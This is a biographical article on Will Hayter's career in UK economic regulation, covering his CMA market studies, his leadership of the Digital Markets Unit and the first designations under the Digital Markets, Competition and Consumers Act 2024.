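# Will Hayter: career in UK regulation and leadership of digital markets work at the Competition and Markets Authority

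## From consulting and Ofcom to the CMA and the Cabinet Office (to early 2021)

Will Hayter leads the regulation of the largest technology firms at the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition and consumer protection authority. He has been its Executive Director for Digital Markets, with a seat on its board, since 1 February 2024, according to the CMA's *Will Hayter* page. He previously worked in strategy consulting, at the communications regulator Ofcom, and at a small body that coordinates the UK's regulators. He also held several earlier jobs at the CMA and a Brexit post at the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. Few public documents from those years contain his own words, but several describe the institutions he worked for and the inquiries he ran.

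The CMA is a government department, but it decides cases independently of ministers. It reviews mergers, pursues cartels and enforces consumer protection law. Much of this work is what lawyers call ex post enforcement, which begins after the harm. Lord Tyrie, then the CMA's chair, described it to MPs in the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee's *Oral evidence* (2019): "Somebody has done something wrong; you go and hunt down the specific case." The alternative, ex ante regulation, sets rules in advance for how a firm must behave.

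Andrea Coscelli, then the CMA's chief executive, gave the same MPs an example of why the difference matters. A business that sells through Amazon Marketplace has a month of delivery problems. Amazon moves it from page 1 of the listings to page 15, and it loses 95% of its trade. If the CMA takes two and a half years to investigate, the business will have failed before the CMA reaches a decision. Coscelli said one solution was to regulate the platform in advance. Another was to let the CMA reach a preliminary decision within six to nine months, which was very hard under the law at the time.

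In a market study, the CMA examines how a whole market works, without needing to suspect any firm of breaking the law. A study can lead to enforcement cases, recommendations to regulators or work with the businesses concerned, according to the law firm RPC's note *Digital comparison tools*. A study's recommendations are not binding, but the CMA can follow it with a longer market investigation, after which it can impose remedies itself. Hayter led two market studies, and the main proposals in both needed somebody else to act on them.

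### Consulting, Ofcom and the UK Regulators Network

Hayter began in strategy consulting and later became a project director at Ofcom. The fullest account of his early career is the speaker's note in *Virtual Live Briefing* (2022), which WIG, a membership organisation, published when he addressed its members. No public source names the consultancy or his projects at Ofcom, or gives the dates of either job.

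The first firm date in Hayter's career is 19 March 2014, when seven regulators launched the UK Regulators Network (UKRN) with him as its first Director. The seven covered aviation, financial services, communications, energy, water, rail, and utilities in Northern Ireland. Monitor, then the health services regulator in England, and the Water Industry Commission for Scotland took part as observers. Each regulator worked under its own statute. Their stated aims at the launch were to make economic regulation more consistent across industries and cheaper to run, and to help people understand better how it served consumers (UKRN, 2014).

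Hayter's office consisted of only two people, drawn from the regulators' staff. It had to make sure that joint projects finished on time and that somebody used the results, and to strengthen the links between the regulators. The chief executives met as a group to set strategy, and a second group of senior staff managed delivery. The regulators shared the running costs and rotated the chair every year, according to the rail regulator ORR's press release, *UK Regulators launch new network to bring cross-sector regulation closer together* (2014). The network also had to respect each member's independence, so Hayter's job was persuasion and project management.

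The first work programme had four main subjects:

- investment projects that span several sectors
- consumer engagement and switching, meaning how readily people compare suppliers and move between them
- the resilience and cyber-security of networks
- the overall affordability of regulated services for households

The network published its report on engagement and switching on 17 December 2014, according to the Utility Regulator's *United Kingdom Regulators Network* page. No source gives the date of Hayter's departure, so it is unclear whether he was still Director then. UKRN now has 21 member regulators.

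### The study of comparison sites

The first CMA inquiry that Hayter is known to have led also dealt with switching. It examined digital comparison tools, the websites and apps on which people compare car insurance, energy tariffs or broadband deals and, often, buy or switch. The CMA opened the inquiry on 29 September 2016, published an update paper the following March and issued the final report on 26 September 2017, two days before the statutory deadline, according to the timetable in the CMA's *Digital comparison tools market study* (2016). When the CMA announced Hayter's promotion to its board in January 2024, it listed "a Director in Markets" among his previous posts there, without dates.

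These sites save people time and put suppliers under pressure to offer better deals. The CMA wanted to know whether they explained clearly enough what they did and whether they competed hard enough with one another. Halfway through the study, the CMA (2017) reported fairly reassuring results from its survey of more than 4,000 users. Only 11% expected a single site to show every deal, 82% were happy with the choice on offer, and about two-thirds used more than one site. The CMA's background paper *How DCTs treat consumers* found that many sites appeared to treat people well in most respects, but it raised some potential concerns that the sites ought to fix before these grew.

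The sharper finding concerned "most favoured nation" clauses, which a comparison site uses to stop a supplier from offering a better price on a competing site. If a new site charges insurers a lower commission in the hope that they will pass the saving on to its users, the clause forbids the lower price, and the new site loses its best way of winning customers. Financial Institutions News' *Digital comparison tools* (2017) reported that the CMA had expressed strong concern about such clauses and opened a separate investigation into one site's contracts with home insurers. That case arose from evidence found in the study and was the part of the work that the CMA could pursue on its own authority.

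The CMA made the rest of its proposals as 21 recommendations, which its *Digital Comparison Tools Market Study* page lists with the replies. It said that sites should be Clear, Accurate, Responsible and Easy to use (CARE). They should also work with suppliers and regulators on better measures of quality, because ranking offers on price alone encourages suppliers to strip down their products. The CMA asked ministers to consider giving the energy and telecoms regulators powers over comparison sites. It asked the Financial Conduct Authority, which already regulated sites that sold insurance, to look at ways for people to get quotes from several sites more easily. It also repeated an earlier request for a power to fine firms that break consumer protection law.

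The CMA recommended that regulators use the UKRN, Hayter's previous employer, to take a consistent approach to comparison sites. The network set up a project team to help five regulators do so.

The government's first reply was a short, friendly letter from Margot James, the minister for consumers. In *Government response to the Competition and Market Authority's (CMA) Market Study*, James (2017) wrote that comparison tools were mostly beneficial. She accepted the case for fining powers and promised to introduce them "when opportunity allows". On energy, she pointed to a call for evidence already under way at Ofgem, the energy regulator, and on telecoms, to Ofcom's review of its voluntary accreditation scheme. A full response was to follow in spring 2018. In their own replies, the regulators mostly promised to consider the points. Eighteen months after the minister's letter, Tyrie told MPs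 that the CMA still had no power to fine in consumer cases.

### The study of the audit market

Hayter's second study, on auditing, had far higher political stakes. Auditors check whether a company's accounts give a true picture of its finances, and investors, lenders and pension funds rely on their findings. The collapses of the retailer BHS and the contractor Carillion had raised doubts about the quality of audits. The business secretary asked the CMA to be ambitious and move quickly, and it published its final report on 18 April 2019.

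The CMA's *Statutory audit services market study* (2019) traced poor audits to the structure of the market as well as to weak regulation. Companies choose their own auditors, and the board committees that handle the choice are only a partial safeguard. Companies also have few firms to choose from. PwC, KPMG, EY and Deloitte carried out 97% of the audits of the FTSE 350, the largest companies on the London stock market. The UK had eight large international firms before 1987, and with only four left, the failure of another would damage the whole market. All four earned most of their money from work other than audit, which gave them reasons to focus on things other than sceptical auditing.

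The CMA made four recommendations to the government:

- **Audit committees.** A regulator should supervise the committees that select and oversee auditors, and hold them to account for putting quality first.
- **Joint audit.** Large companies should have to appoint two firms to audit them together, so that challengers from outside the Big Four gain experience and capacity. The largest and most complex companies would be exempt at first, as would any company that chose a challenger as its sole auditor. The regulator could order a second firm to review exempt audits while they were in progress.
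- **Operational split.** The Big Four should run their audit practices separately from the rest of their business.
- **Review.** The regulator should assess progress after five years.

The CMA conceded in its report that every option involved trade-offs and would take time to work. It also decided against a full market investigation, reasoning that the business secretary could weigh all the possible reforms together and that recommendations would let the sector move forward without delay. The obvious drawback was that this left the remedies to a government absorbed by Brexit. Seven weeks later Tyrie was still hoping for legislation. He told MPs that ministers wanted to act on audit, but that getting them to act early would be hard.

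### Policy and International, and the hearing of June 2019

By then Hayter was the CMA's Senior Director for Policy and International. No source gives the date he took the job or shows whether he already held it while he ran the audit study. WIG's note lists duties covering policy for the CMA's enforcement and markets work, digital markets, proposals for reforming competition and consumer law, Brexit, and relations with authorities overseas. It assigns them to his later job at the Digital Markets Unit (DMU), the CMA's team for the largest technology firms, but they fit the Policy and International title much better and probably date from that period.

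In February 2019 Tyrie sent the government proposed reforms that would make the consumer interest the CMA's paramount duty, oblige it to work faster, and give it fining powers in consumer cases and quicker interim measures. He told the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee that he had worked on the ideas for six months with senior staff, but did not say who had drafted which proposals.

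Hayter appeared before that committee on 5 June 2019, beside Tyrie and Coscelli. He answered two of the MPs' 69 questions, both about audit. Rachel Reeves, who chaired the committee, asked whether a legal challenge to the audit study could hold up reform. Tyrie passed the question to Hayter, who he said had "led the work on audit". Hayter replied that talk of an appeal was, as far as the CMA knew, "mostly speculation in the press", and that the effect of any appeal would depend on what it contained. He saw no reason in principle for delay if the government meant to consult on the CMA's proposals alongside those of Sir John Kingman, who had reviewed the audit regulator.

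In his second answer, he said that the CMA had worked closely with the Financial Reporting Council, the regulator that Kingman had reviewed, and with Kingman's team, including on the proposal to give the regulator a duty to promote competition. The CMA had also contributed to a further review of audit by Sir Donald Brydon. Both answers were careful and procedural. Tyrie argued for the remedies themselves, and said that he would look again at a full break-up of the big firms if the milder measures failed.

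Hayter said nothing at the hearing about digital regulation, which later became central to his career, but his superiors discussed it at length. A panel led by the economist Jason Furman had just advised the Treasury to create a digital markets unit. Tyrie thought Furman was really proposing a regulator, and had heard that Whitehall departments replaced that word with "unit" at a late stage. Coscelli said the new function could go to the CMA, Ofcom or a new body. He called all three options valid, and Tyrie said the two of them had not made up their minds.

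Hayter did not speak on Brexit either, although it fell within his brief. While the UK was a member of the EU, the European Commission handled the largest competition cases, including three against Google that had ended in fines of about €8 billion. After Brexit the CMA would have to run such cases itself, in parallel with Brussels, and the government had given it an extra £20 million to do so. Tyrie estimated that leaving without a deal would take between 100 and 200 staff off their existing work, and he had failed to get the Commission to discuss how the two sides would share information afterwards. Contacts elsewhere therefore mattered more, and Tyrie mentioned that he and Hayter had recently spent a week at a meeting of the International Competition Network, where competition authorities from around the world share their experience.

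### The Transition Hub

Hayter next worked on Brexit for the government, as Director of the Transition Hub. The CMA's biography places the post in "Cabinet Office / 10 Downing Street", so it served the centre of government rather than a single department. The UK left the EU on 31 January 2020, but EU rules continued to apply until the end of that year. The government then had to prepare for leaving the single market and the customs union with or without a trade deal, as the Institute for Government's *No-deal Brexit* explainer pointed out. Much of the preparation fell to businesses and public bodies outside Whitehall. At a hearing in October 2020, the chair of the Public Accounts Committee (2020) said that preparations for leaving the EU had cost more than £4 billion and involved over 22,000 civil servants.

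Less is publicly known about Hayter's own part in this than about any other period of his career. The law firm Osborne Clarke described his work as Brexit transition policy. A UK government press release of 7 April 2021, *New watchdog to boost online competition launches*, described it as "supporting the UK's transition out of the EU". Neither the firm, the government nor the CMA gives the dates of the post, the size of his team or any decision he took. He was still at the CMA in June 2019, and the April 2021 release announced his return there as interim head of the new DMU from early May.

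## Leading the Digital Markets Unit before it had legal powers (2021 to January 2024)

### Why the government created the unit

The idea for the unit that Hayter took over in May 2021 came from Jason Furman's Digital Competition Expert Panel, which reported to the Treasury in 2019. Its report, *Unlocking digital competition*, argued that many digital markets "tip", so that one firm ends up with most of the customers. A large platform has lower costs and more data, and it attracts users because other users are already there. The panel accepted that this could be efficient, but said it could also raise prices, weaken privacy and discourage new ideas. It doubted that new technology alone would dislodge the leaders. IBM and Microsoft had lost their dominance partly because governments brought antitrust cases against them.

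The five largest platforms had made more than 400 acquisitions in ten years, and no competition authority had blocked any of them. The panel wanted a digital markets unit to write a code of conduct for firms with "strategic market status" (SMS), meaning lasting power over a market that acts as a bottleneck for others. The unit would also make it easier for people to move their personal data between services, and could require platforms to open some data to competitors. The panel conceded that regulators know far less about these businesses than the companies do, and that companies sometimes capture their regulators.

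The CMA supplied much of the evidence in July 2020. Advertisers spent about £14 billion online in the UK in 2019, around 80% of it with Google or Facebook, according to the CMA's *Online platforms and digital advertising market study* (2020).

| | Google | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Main UK market | Search advertising, £7.3 billion | Display advertising, £5.5 billion |
| Share of that market | More than 90% | More than 50% |
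| Prices or revenue | Prices 30–40% above Bing's for comparable searches | Revenue per user up from under £5 in 2011 to over £50 in 2019 |
| Return on capital | Well above 40% | More than 50% |
| UK profit above the benchmark for a fair return, 2018 | £1.7 billion | £650 million |

Google also paid about £1.2 billion in 2019 to be the default search engine on phones and browsers in the UK. Default status brings in more searches, which help Google improve its results and earn the money to keep paying for default status. The CMA concluded that its existing powers, which let it act against one practice at a time, could not break cycles like this. It asked the government for a code of conduct and a unit to enforce it. As with audit, it decided against opening a market investigation.

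Hayter was close to this work, but there is no evidence that he ran any of it. The CMA's *June board meeting minutes* (2019) record that he gained a seat on its Case and Policy Committee that month as Senior Director for Policy and International. He attended the April 2020 meeting where the board heard an update on the platforms study (CMA, 2020), though the study had its own team. He also attended in June, when the board agreed to publish the report, but the minutes record no contribution from him (CMA, 2020). He is not among the staff listed in the minutes for 9 December (CMA, 2020), so he had probably left for the Transition Hub by then.

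In its *Government response to CMA digital advertising market study*, published on 27 November 2020, the UK government accepted that Google and Facebook had market power and promised to set up the unit inside the CMA from April 2021. It backed an enforceable code but agreed only in principle to stronger measures, such as making a firm share its data or separate parts of its business, because of the risk of unintended consequences.

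The CMA led a taskforce with Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator, to work out the details. The government had commissioned it in March 2020, according to the CMA's *A new pro-competition regime for digital markets*. Hausfeld, a law firm, explained in *Digital Markets Unit launched* that the taskforce recommended a separate code for each SMS firm and fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The taskforce expected only a few firms to qualify.

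### What a unit in shadow form could do

The DMU opened on 7 April 2021, and Hayter arrived as interim head in early May. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) lists him as Senior Director, without the word "interim", when he gave evidence on 2 November. No source gives the date the post became permanent.

The unit began in "shadow form", which meant that it existed within the CMA but had no legal powers of its own. Under its terms of reference, the UK government's *Digital Markets Unit (non-statutory)* (2021), it had four roles:

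- preparing for the new regime, for example by hiring staff and drafting guidance
- advising the government on the legislation
- gathering evidence on digital markets
- building relationships with companies, academics and other regulators

The Digital Markets Unit could not designate a firm, impose a rule or fine anyone. Officials from the CMA, the Treasury and two other departments agreed its programme of advice, so Hayter did not set that part of the agenda alone. The unit had funding for roughly 55 to 60 staff, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport* (2021).

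Early on, the Digital Secretary, Oliver Dowden, asked the unit to work with Ofcom on how a code might govern dealings between platforms and the news publishers that rely on them for readers. Coscelli told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in February 2022 that the two regulators had delivered their advice the previous November (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2022). He also said that the CMA could do nothing about payments to publishers until Parliament acted.

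Meanwhile, the CMA used its existing powers. It was investigating Apple's App Store, Meta's use of data and Google's plans to change how advertisers track people online, and it had blocked Meta's purchase of Giphy, a library of animated images. In 2022 it also completed a market study of mobile ecosystems, covering app stores, browsers and phone operating systems. Hayter later told MPs that the study had traced various problems to the dominance of Apple's and Google's operating systems.

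Hayter's public work in these months was largely to explain a regime that did not yet exist. He told the Lords in November 2021 that the aim was to move from "backward-looking enforcement" to regulation that could prevent harm. He added that this should not mean a "rush to regulate", because SMS was intended to be a high bar.

A month later he faced some of the industry's objections on a panel, which the trade association techUK wrote up in *Competition in digital markets* (2021). Victoria Luxardo Jeffries, Meta's head of competition policy, called some of the planned interventions highly intrusive and wanted the legislation to define them clearly. She also feared that special merger rules for SMS firms would lead the CMA to block harmless deals. Sam Dumitriu of The Entrepreneurs Network, which speaks for start-ups, pointed out that many founders hope to sell to a bigger company. Hayter agreed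 that a regulator can block too many deals, but said the rules would affect only a few and founders could still sell to other buyers.

John Penrose, a Conservative MP who had written a report on competition policy for the government, warned that regulators tend to use rules set in advance even when older powers would be enough. Hayter replied that the CMA wanted to be able to remove a firm's strategic market status as well as grant it. A former Ofcom official, he compared the plan with the early regulation of telecoms networks, where the hope was that rules would fall away as competition grew. It was not yet clear that the digital markets regime could work that way.

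Recruitment also took up much of his attention. In *CMA’s Digital Markets Unit*, an article for a competition policy website, Hayter (2022) described the unit's purpose and invited readers to work there. In February 2022 he told the Lords that the unit still had about 60 people and would probably need three times as many. It had to recruit data scientists, economists and lawyers on civil service pay, in competition with the companies it would regulate. The previous November he had called this one of the biggest risks to delivery, and he said he still thought so.

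### The wait for legislation

Ministers had promised in November 2020 to legislate "as soon as parliamentary time allows", and they used much the same phrase when the unit opened. They planned to consult in early 2021, but the consultation ran from 20 July to 1 October, according to Clifford Chance (2022). The IEA (2022), a free-market think tank, noted that the government published its response in May 2022 without the draft legislation observers had expected. The Queen's Speech that month announced only a draft bill, according to RPC's *New digital regulators on the 2023 horizon*. In November the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, brought the legislation forward into that parliamentary year, Zekaria (2022) reported in *UK digital markets regulator to see law to empower it brought forward*.

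The government cited only a shortage of parliamentary time. The design was also difficult. Liza Lovdahl Gormsen, a competition law expert, told a UK Parliament committee on 1 February 2022 that speed had to be balanced against getting things right. A week later, Coscelli said that ranking bills was up to ministers, but he made his impatience clear. The EU was about to finish its own law, the Digital Markets Act. He thought the British plan was probably better designed, because it would tailor rules to each firm, but said a more rigid law that actually passed might be preferable to a long wait.

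The delay also exposed the CMA to criticism. It had chosen in 2020 not to open a market investigation into online advertising, and was now neither regulating that market nor running a full inquiry into it. Coscelli accepted that the complaint was legitimate. He called waiting for the new powers "plan A", explaining that an investigation could take 18 months and would end in a single set of remedies, which might be out of date within two or three years.

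Hayter said he had been a little taken aback by how vehemently experts had criticised the CMA the week before. He argued that the same few firms hold strong positions in several connected markets, and that separate inquiries make it hard to deal with the connections. That was a good reason to want the new regime, but it did little to help the publishers and advertisers who were waiting for it.

Coscelli did most of the talking, and Lord Griffiths eventually said he was "feeling the lack of information from Mr Hayter". Hayter then said that Facebook's share price had gone up when it agreed to pay the US Federal Trade Commission $5 billion, which suggested that investors did not see the fine as much of a punishment. He expected a maximum fine of 10% of global turnover, which could run to tens of billions, to "focus the mind a bit".

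### The hearing of June 2023

Hayter gave evidence to the Commons committee considering the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill on 13 June 2023. He appeared with Sarah Cardell, who had succeeded Coscelli as chief executive, and George Lusty, the CMA's senior director for consumer protection. Cardell answered most of the questions, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witnesses* (2023).

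When Alex Davies-Jones, a Labour frontbencher, asked about priorities, Hayter said the CMA could not get too far ahead of Parliament but would concentrate on where current harm to people, businesses and the economy was likely to be greatest. He pointed to markets the CMA had already examined: digital advertising, search, social media, dealings between platforms and news publishers, and mobile ecosystems.

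Kevin Hollinrake, a business minister, asked how the CMA would answer large companies that feared the regime would inhibit innovation. Hayter described three ways in which it should help:

- Companies that build on top of the platforms, such as app developers, would find it easier to bring out new products.
- Companies that compete directly with the platforms would have a chance of replacing them, so that today's leaders could be "knocked off their perch by tomorrow's innovators".
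- The leaders themselves would face more competition and so have more reason to innovate.

Seema Malhotra, also from the Labour front bench, raised the related objection that regulating SMS firms would discourage investment in British technology. Cardell said her view was "entirely the opposite", because open markets attract investors. When another MP returned to the point, Hayter gave the examples of app developers with "pent-up business" waiting for investment and a UK-based search engine that wanted to expand. These were challengers that stood to gain from the bill, so the examples did not show whether the large platforms would invest less in the UK, which was the harder part of the objection.

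### How the courts should review the unit's decisions

The big platforms fought hardest over appeals. Under the bill, a firm could challenge a decision by judicial review, in which a court asks whether the regulator acted lawfully, followed a fair process and reached a rational conclusion. The platforms wanted a full merits appeal, in which the court would re-examine the evidence and could decide that the regulator was wrong.

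Hayter had told the Lords in February 2022 that a merits appeal would let a company argue the facts again while the harm to other businesses continued. He said this would make it a "one-way bet for incumbents always to appeal and drag it out". He also wanted the CMA's decisions to stay in force during an appeal, so that a company could not gain just by appealing.

Cardell made the case for judicial review more fully at the June 2023 hearing. She said it covers more than procedure. When Meta challenged the Giphy decision, the Competition Appeal Tribunal wrote a judgment of more than 100 pages, more than 50 of them on the CMA's analysis and evidence. Merits appeals in other competition cases often took five or six weeks in court. She said they also changed how companies behaved during investigations, because both sides were preparing for a trial and contested every point.

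Stowell (2023), who chaired the Lords committee, summarised both sides in a letter to the business secretary that July. Apple's Kyle Andeer had told the committee that the bill gave the regulator "sweeping authority" with too little opportunity to challenge it. Monica Ariño of Amazon said that the regulator could make mistakes in such a new regime and needed a stronger check. On the other side, the competition lawyer Damien Geradin said that legal challenges typically lasted five years or more, by which time the business that had complained was bankrupt or the market had changed. Some proposed a compromise, known as "JR+", which would allow merits appeals only for the most important decisions, such as large fines.

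The committee firmly supported judicial review and rejected both JR+ and a time-limited merits appeal. Cardell's Giphy example shows that judges examine the CMA's reasoning closely, but it does not fully answer Amazon's point, since a court can find a decision rational and still think it mistaken. In November 2023 the government gave the companies part of what they wanted by amending the bill to allow merits appeals against fines, while keeping judicial review for most other decisions.

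### The review of AI foundation models

While Parliament debated the bill, the CMA also looked at AI foundation models, the large, general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. In May 2023 it opened an initial review of how the market might develop and what would keep it competitive and protect consumers. In its first report, in September, the CMA proposed seven principles: accountability, access, diversity, choice, flexibility, fair dealing and transparency. Access, for example, meant that developers should be able to obtain the data, computing power and other inputs they need without undue restrictions, and flexibility meant that customers should be able to switch between models or use several.

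The CMA had become more worried by April 2024, when it published an update. It feared that firms controlling the key inputs might withhold them from competitors, that companies already strong in search or phones might steer customers to their own AI services, and that partnerships might extend the power of the same few firms. It had counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia. Cardell presented these findings in public, and the review was the work of the CMA as a whole.

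## Executive director and the start of the statutory regime (February 2024 to the end of 2025)

### The appointment and the preparations

The CMA announced on 29 January 2024 that Hayter would become Executive Director for Digital Markets on 1 February. He had run the unit since 2021, but the CMA advertised the post publicly, and a Civil Service Commissioner managed the competition to keep it fair and open. He reported directly to Cardell and sat on the board as an executive member. According to his CMA biography, he is directly responsible for putting the digital markets regime into practice, including compliance and enforcement. The CMA's *Apple’s mobile platform* page still used that title for him in December 2026.

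Parliament passed the bill on 23 May 2024, shortly before the general election, and it became law the next day, according to BCLP's *Major changes to consumer and competition rules, a new digital regime* (2024). The digital markets part of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (DMCC Act) took effect on 1 January 2025, so Hayter's team had about seven months to prepare.

In July the CMA (2024) named three senior directors to lead preparations for the regime. Cat Batchelor had run the taskforce that designed much of it in 2020. Euan MacMillan, also promoted internally, had a background in economic analysis and programming. Tania Van den Brande came from Ofcom, where she led the work on digital markets, including a study of cloud services. The CMA published its guidance on the regime just before Christmas, after the business secretary had approved it. It also published agreements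 on how it would work with other regulators.

### Who takes the decisions

Hayter leads the staff who investigate, but he cannot designate a firm on his own. Under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, only the full CMA board can open an SMS investigation. A committee can take most of the later decisions, such as whether to designate a firm or impose a rule or fine. At least half of the committee's members must be non-executive directors or members of the CMA's panel of independent people, who decide many of its inquiries.

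The CMA set up the Digital Markets Board Committee for this purpose in 2024. The CMA's *Digital Markets Board Committee (DMBC) terms of reference* (2024) gave it exploratory work until the powers took effect. The committee consists of the CMA's chair, five non-executives, at least one panel member, the chief executive and three executive directors, including Hayter. Members try to reach consensus and vote if they cannot. The register of board members' interests, which the CMA (2025) updated in May, confirms that Hayter sits on the committee and lists no outside jobs or financial interests for him.

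Sub-committees drawn from the main committee decide individual cases. The CMA's *Digital Markets Board Committee terms of reference* (2025) reserve seats for Hayter's post and the chief executive on every sub-committee that deals with designations and rules. In the Google search case, he sat with Cardell, the panel member Robin Foster, and two non-executives, Dame Patricia Hodgson and Cyrus Mehta. He had one vote in five on a case that his staff had prepared, and the three outsiders could outvote him and Cardell. Separate sub-committees, which need only one member of staff, decide on breaches and fines. Hayter may sit on those but has no reserved seat.

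### The Lords hearing of 7 January 2025

Six days after the regime began, Hayter and Cardell appeared before the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. The CMA had announced that morning that it would open two SMS investigations in January and probably a third towards the middle of the year, without naming the firms. Cardell said it would start the first two a week or two apart, partly for internal governance reasons. Hayter added that small companies with an interest in both investigations would otherwise face the same deadlines for both.

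Asked whether the unit was ready, Hayter discussed its legal tools, procedures, knowledge of the markets and people. Building up that knowledge had taken the most staff over the years. The CMA now had about 100 data specialists and business and financial analysts in total. He said recruitment, which he had earlier called one of the biggest risks, was still not "entirely straightforward", though people from the largest technology firms had been applying. Cardell confirmed that the unit was still subject to civil service pay rules, which the committee had once asked the Treasury to relax.

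Hayter himself raised the risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the companies it oversees. This was an obvious worry because the CMA had promised a "participative approach" that involved constant contact with those companies. He said this did not mean "cosiness" with them. The CMA also had to seek out their competitors, customers and advertisers, many of whom had no lawyers to represent them.

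Baroness Wheatcroft said the big companies had used every trick in the book to avoid complying fully with the EU's Digital Markets Act, and she doubted that asking nicely would work better in the UK. Hayter replied that the friendly approach was backed by large fines, and cited the saying about speaking softly and carrying a big stick. When she asked how long he would tolerate delay, he declined to set a date.

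He also thought it was too early to say whether the British design was better than the European one, which applies a single list of obligations to all seven companies it covers. He was more definite about the fear that companies would hold back new products. When Apple set out its plans for releasing its AI features, it had cited uncertainty over the EU's interoperability rule, which concerns how well its products must work with those of other firms. Hayter could not see the UK ending up with a rule like that, because the CMA would first work through any requirement with the firm and others affected.

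Wheatcroft then pushed him to put a figure on the harm to the UK. He could offer only the excess profits in the CMA's 2020 advertising study and its estimate that digital advertising cost about £500 per household, and he pointed out that both figures were old. He thought the larger loss was probably in new services that never reached the market, which nobody can count. He may well be right, but that makes the regime's main benefit very hard to test.

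Lord Hall asked what the CMA would do about technology firms that use their dominance to obtain data for training AI models. Hayter said publishers had raised the problem, particularly the link between letting Google index their pages for search and letting it use them for AI. He said the CMA had not formally gathered evidence on it recently and would do so if an early investigation covered the subject. He saw no need for a competition law specific to AI, because the DMCC Act does not mention AI or any other technology and relies on broad economic concepts, so the CMA could apply it to market power in AI. He left other kinds of AI legislation to the government.

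### How Google search went through the process

A week later, on 14 January, the CMA opened its first SMS investigation, into Google's general search and search advertising. It chose search because of the potential effect on people, businesses and the economy, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision*.

The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* allows the CMA to start investigating a firm once it has reasonable grounds to think it may be able to designate the firm. The CMA then has nine months to decide, counted from the day it notifies the firm. If it misses the deadline, the law treats it as having decided against designation. The CMA can extend the period once, by up to three months, for special reasons. It can also extend it when somebody withholds information the CMA needs.

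To designate a firm, the CMA must find that the digital activity and the firm meet four conditions:

- The activity has a link to the UK, for example a significant number of British users.
- The firm has substantial and entrenched market power in the activity, judged by looking at least five years ahead.
- It holds a position of strategic significance. Great size can be enough, as can the dependence of many other businesses on the activity, the ability to extend power into other activities, or strong influence over how other companies behave.
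- Its group has turnover of more than £25 billion worldwide or more than £1 billion in the UK.

The CMA's *Google's general search and search advertising services* page gives the dates for the rest of the case. The CMA took initial comments until 3 February and met publishers, advertisers and specialised search companies. On 24 June it published a proposed decision for consultation, as the law requires, and took responses until 22 July. The timetable also allowed for Google to argue its case in person that month before Hayter and the other decision makers. The CMA issued its final decision on 10 October, three days before the deadline.

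The CMA (2025) found that Google met the tests. Hayter, speaking for the CMA in the announcement, said more than 90% of UK searches were made on Google. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's AI-based search features, so the publishers' complaint that Lord Hall had raised now fell partly within the regime. The designation excludes Gemini, Google's separate AI assistant, though the CMA said it could revisit this as the market developed. It covers news results on the search page, but not the Google News app.

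Designation lasts five years, and the CMA must begin a review at least nine months before it ends. It is not a finding that a firm broke the law, and it imposed no immediate requirements on Google.

### What designation lets the CMA do

The CMA's main tool is the conduct requirement, a binding rule on how the firm must behave in the designated activity. Under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, each requirement must be proportionate and serve at least one of three aims: fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. The CMA can impose only the types of requirement listed in the Act. For example, it can require a firm to trade on fair and reasonable terms or to warn users before a major change. It can also forbid a firm from favouring its own products, using data unfairly or restricting how other companies' products work with its own. The CMA must consult the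 public before imposing a requirement, and it can do this while it is still deciding whether to designate the firm.

A pro-competition intervention is meant to address features of a market that hold back competition. It requires a separate investigation of up to nine months, which only the CMA's board can open. The resulting order can apply beyond the designated activity, and the CMA can test a remedy on some of a firm's users before settling on it. The CMA can also make recommendations to other public bodies.

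If the CMA suspects that a firm has broken a conduct requirement, it has six months to investigate and can issue an interim order to prevent damage. The firm can defend itself by showing that its conduct brings users benefits that outweigh the harm to competition and could not be achieved another way. If the defence fails, the CMA can order the firm to stop, prevent a repeat and deal with any damage. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover, as the taskforce had recommended, and injured parties can also sue for damages, as Armstrong Teasdale's *Implications for Business of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumer Act 2024* explained.

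The CMA also has a last resort for disputes over payment, which matters to news publishers in particular. If a firm breaches an order to agree fair terms and nothing else will work in reasonable time, the CMA can ask each side for its final offer and impose one of the two. Both sides have a reason to be moderate, because a side that makes an extreme offer risks having the other's imposed. The process is long, because the CMA must first designate the firm, impose a requirement to trade fairly, find a breach, make an order and establish that the firm has breached the order as well.

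Firms can challenge most of these decisions before the Competition Appeal Tribunal, but only by judicial review, the standard Hayter had defended in Parliament. Henderson Chambers' *A new legal dawn for big tech in the UK* (2025) predicted a number of early challenges because the regime was untested.

### A new chair and a new steer

The government replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, after about two years, while the first cases were starting. Board Agenda's *CMA appoints Doug Gurr as interim chair* (2025) reported on 22 January that the business secretary had appointed Gurr, a former president of Amazon China. The CMA had opened the Google search case eight days earlier, and it opened two more the next day, into Apple's and Google's mobile platforms.

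The change affected Hayter's work directly, because Gurr also became chair of the Digital Markets Board Committee. Under the CMA's rules, a sub-committee must consult that chair and take his views into account before it designates a firm or imposes a conduct requirement. The chair can vote on a sub-committee only if he is a member of it. All three cases that began in January 2025 ended in designation.

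The appointment remained contentious. In February 2026, MPs decided that Gurr had the competence and independence for a full term, but they wanted "risk mitigation measures" (Menon, 2026, *Curb antitrust enforcement risk, UK lawmakers say*). They also asked the government to state clearly that it expected the CMA to use its digital powers rigorously. At a conference in March, Bokkerink went further, arguing that the government had completely reversed its view of competition and was helping digital monopolies to grow (Menon, 2026, *UK policy speeds up digital monopolization, former CMA chair Bokkerink says*). He was not a neutral observer, because he had lost his post to Gurr, but he knew the CMA from the inside.

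In 2025 the government also issued a new strategic steer, which sets out policy aims the CMA should have regard to. A CMA recruitment notice describes the steer as non-binding. The steer emphasised economic growth, and in keeping with this, the CMA's *Annual Plan 2026 to 2027* presents growth and household prosperity as the goal of the CMA's own strategy. For the digital cases, the CMA linked the steer to a preference for targeted measures where it could make a difference in the UK, and for measures consistent with action in the EU and US.

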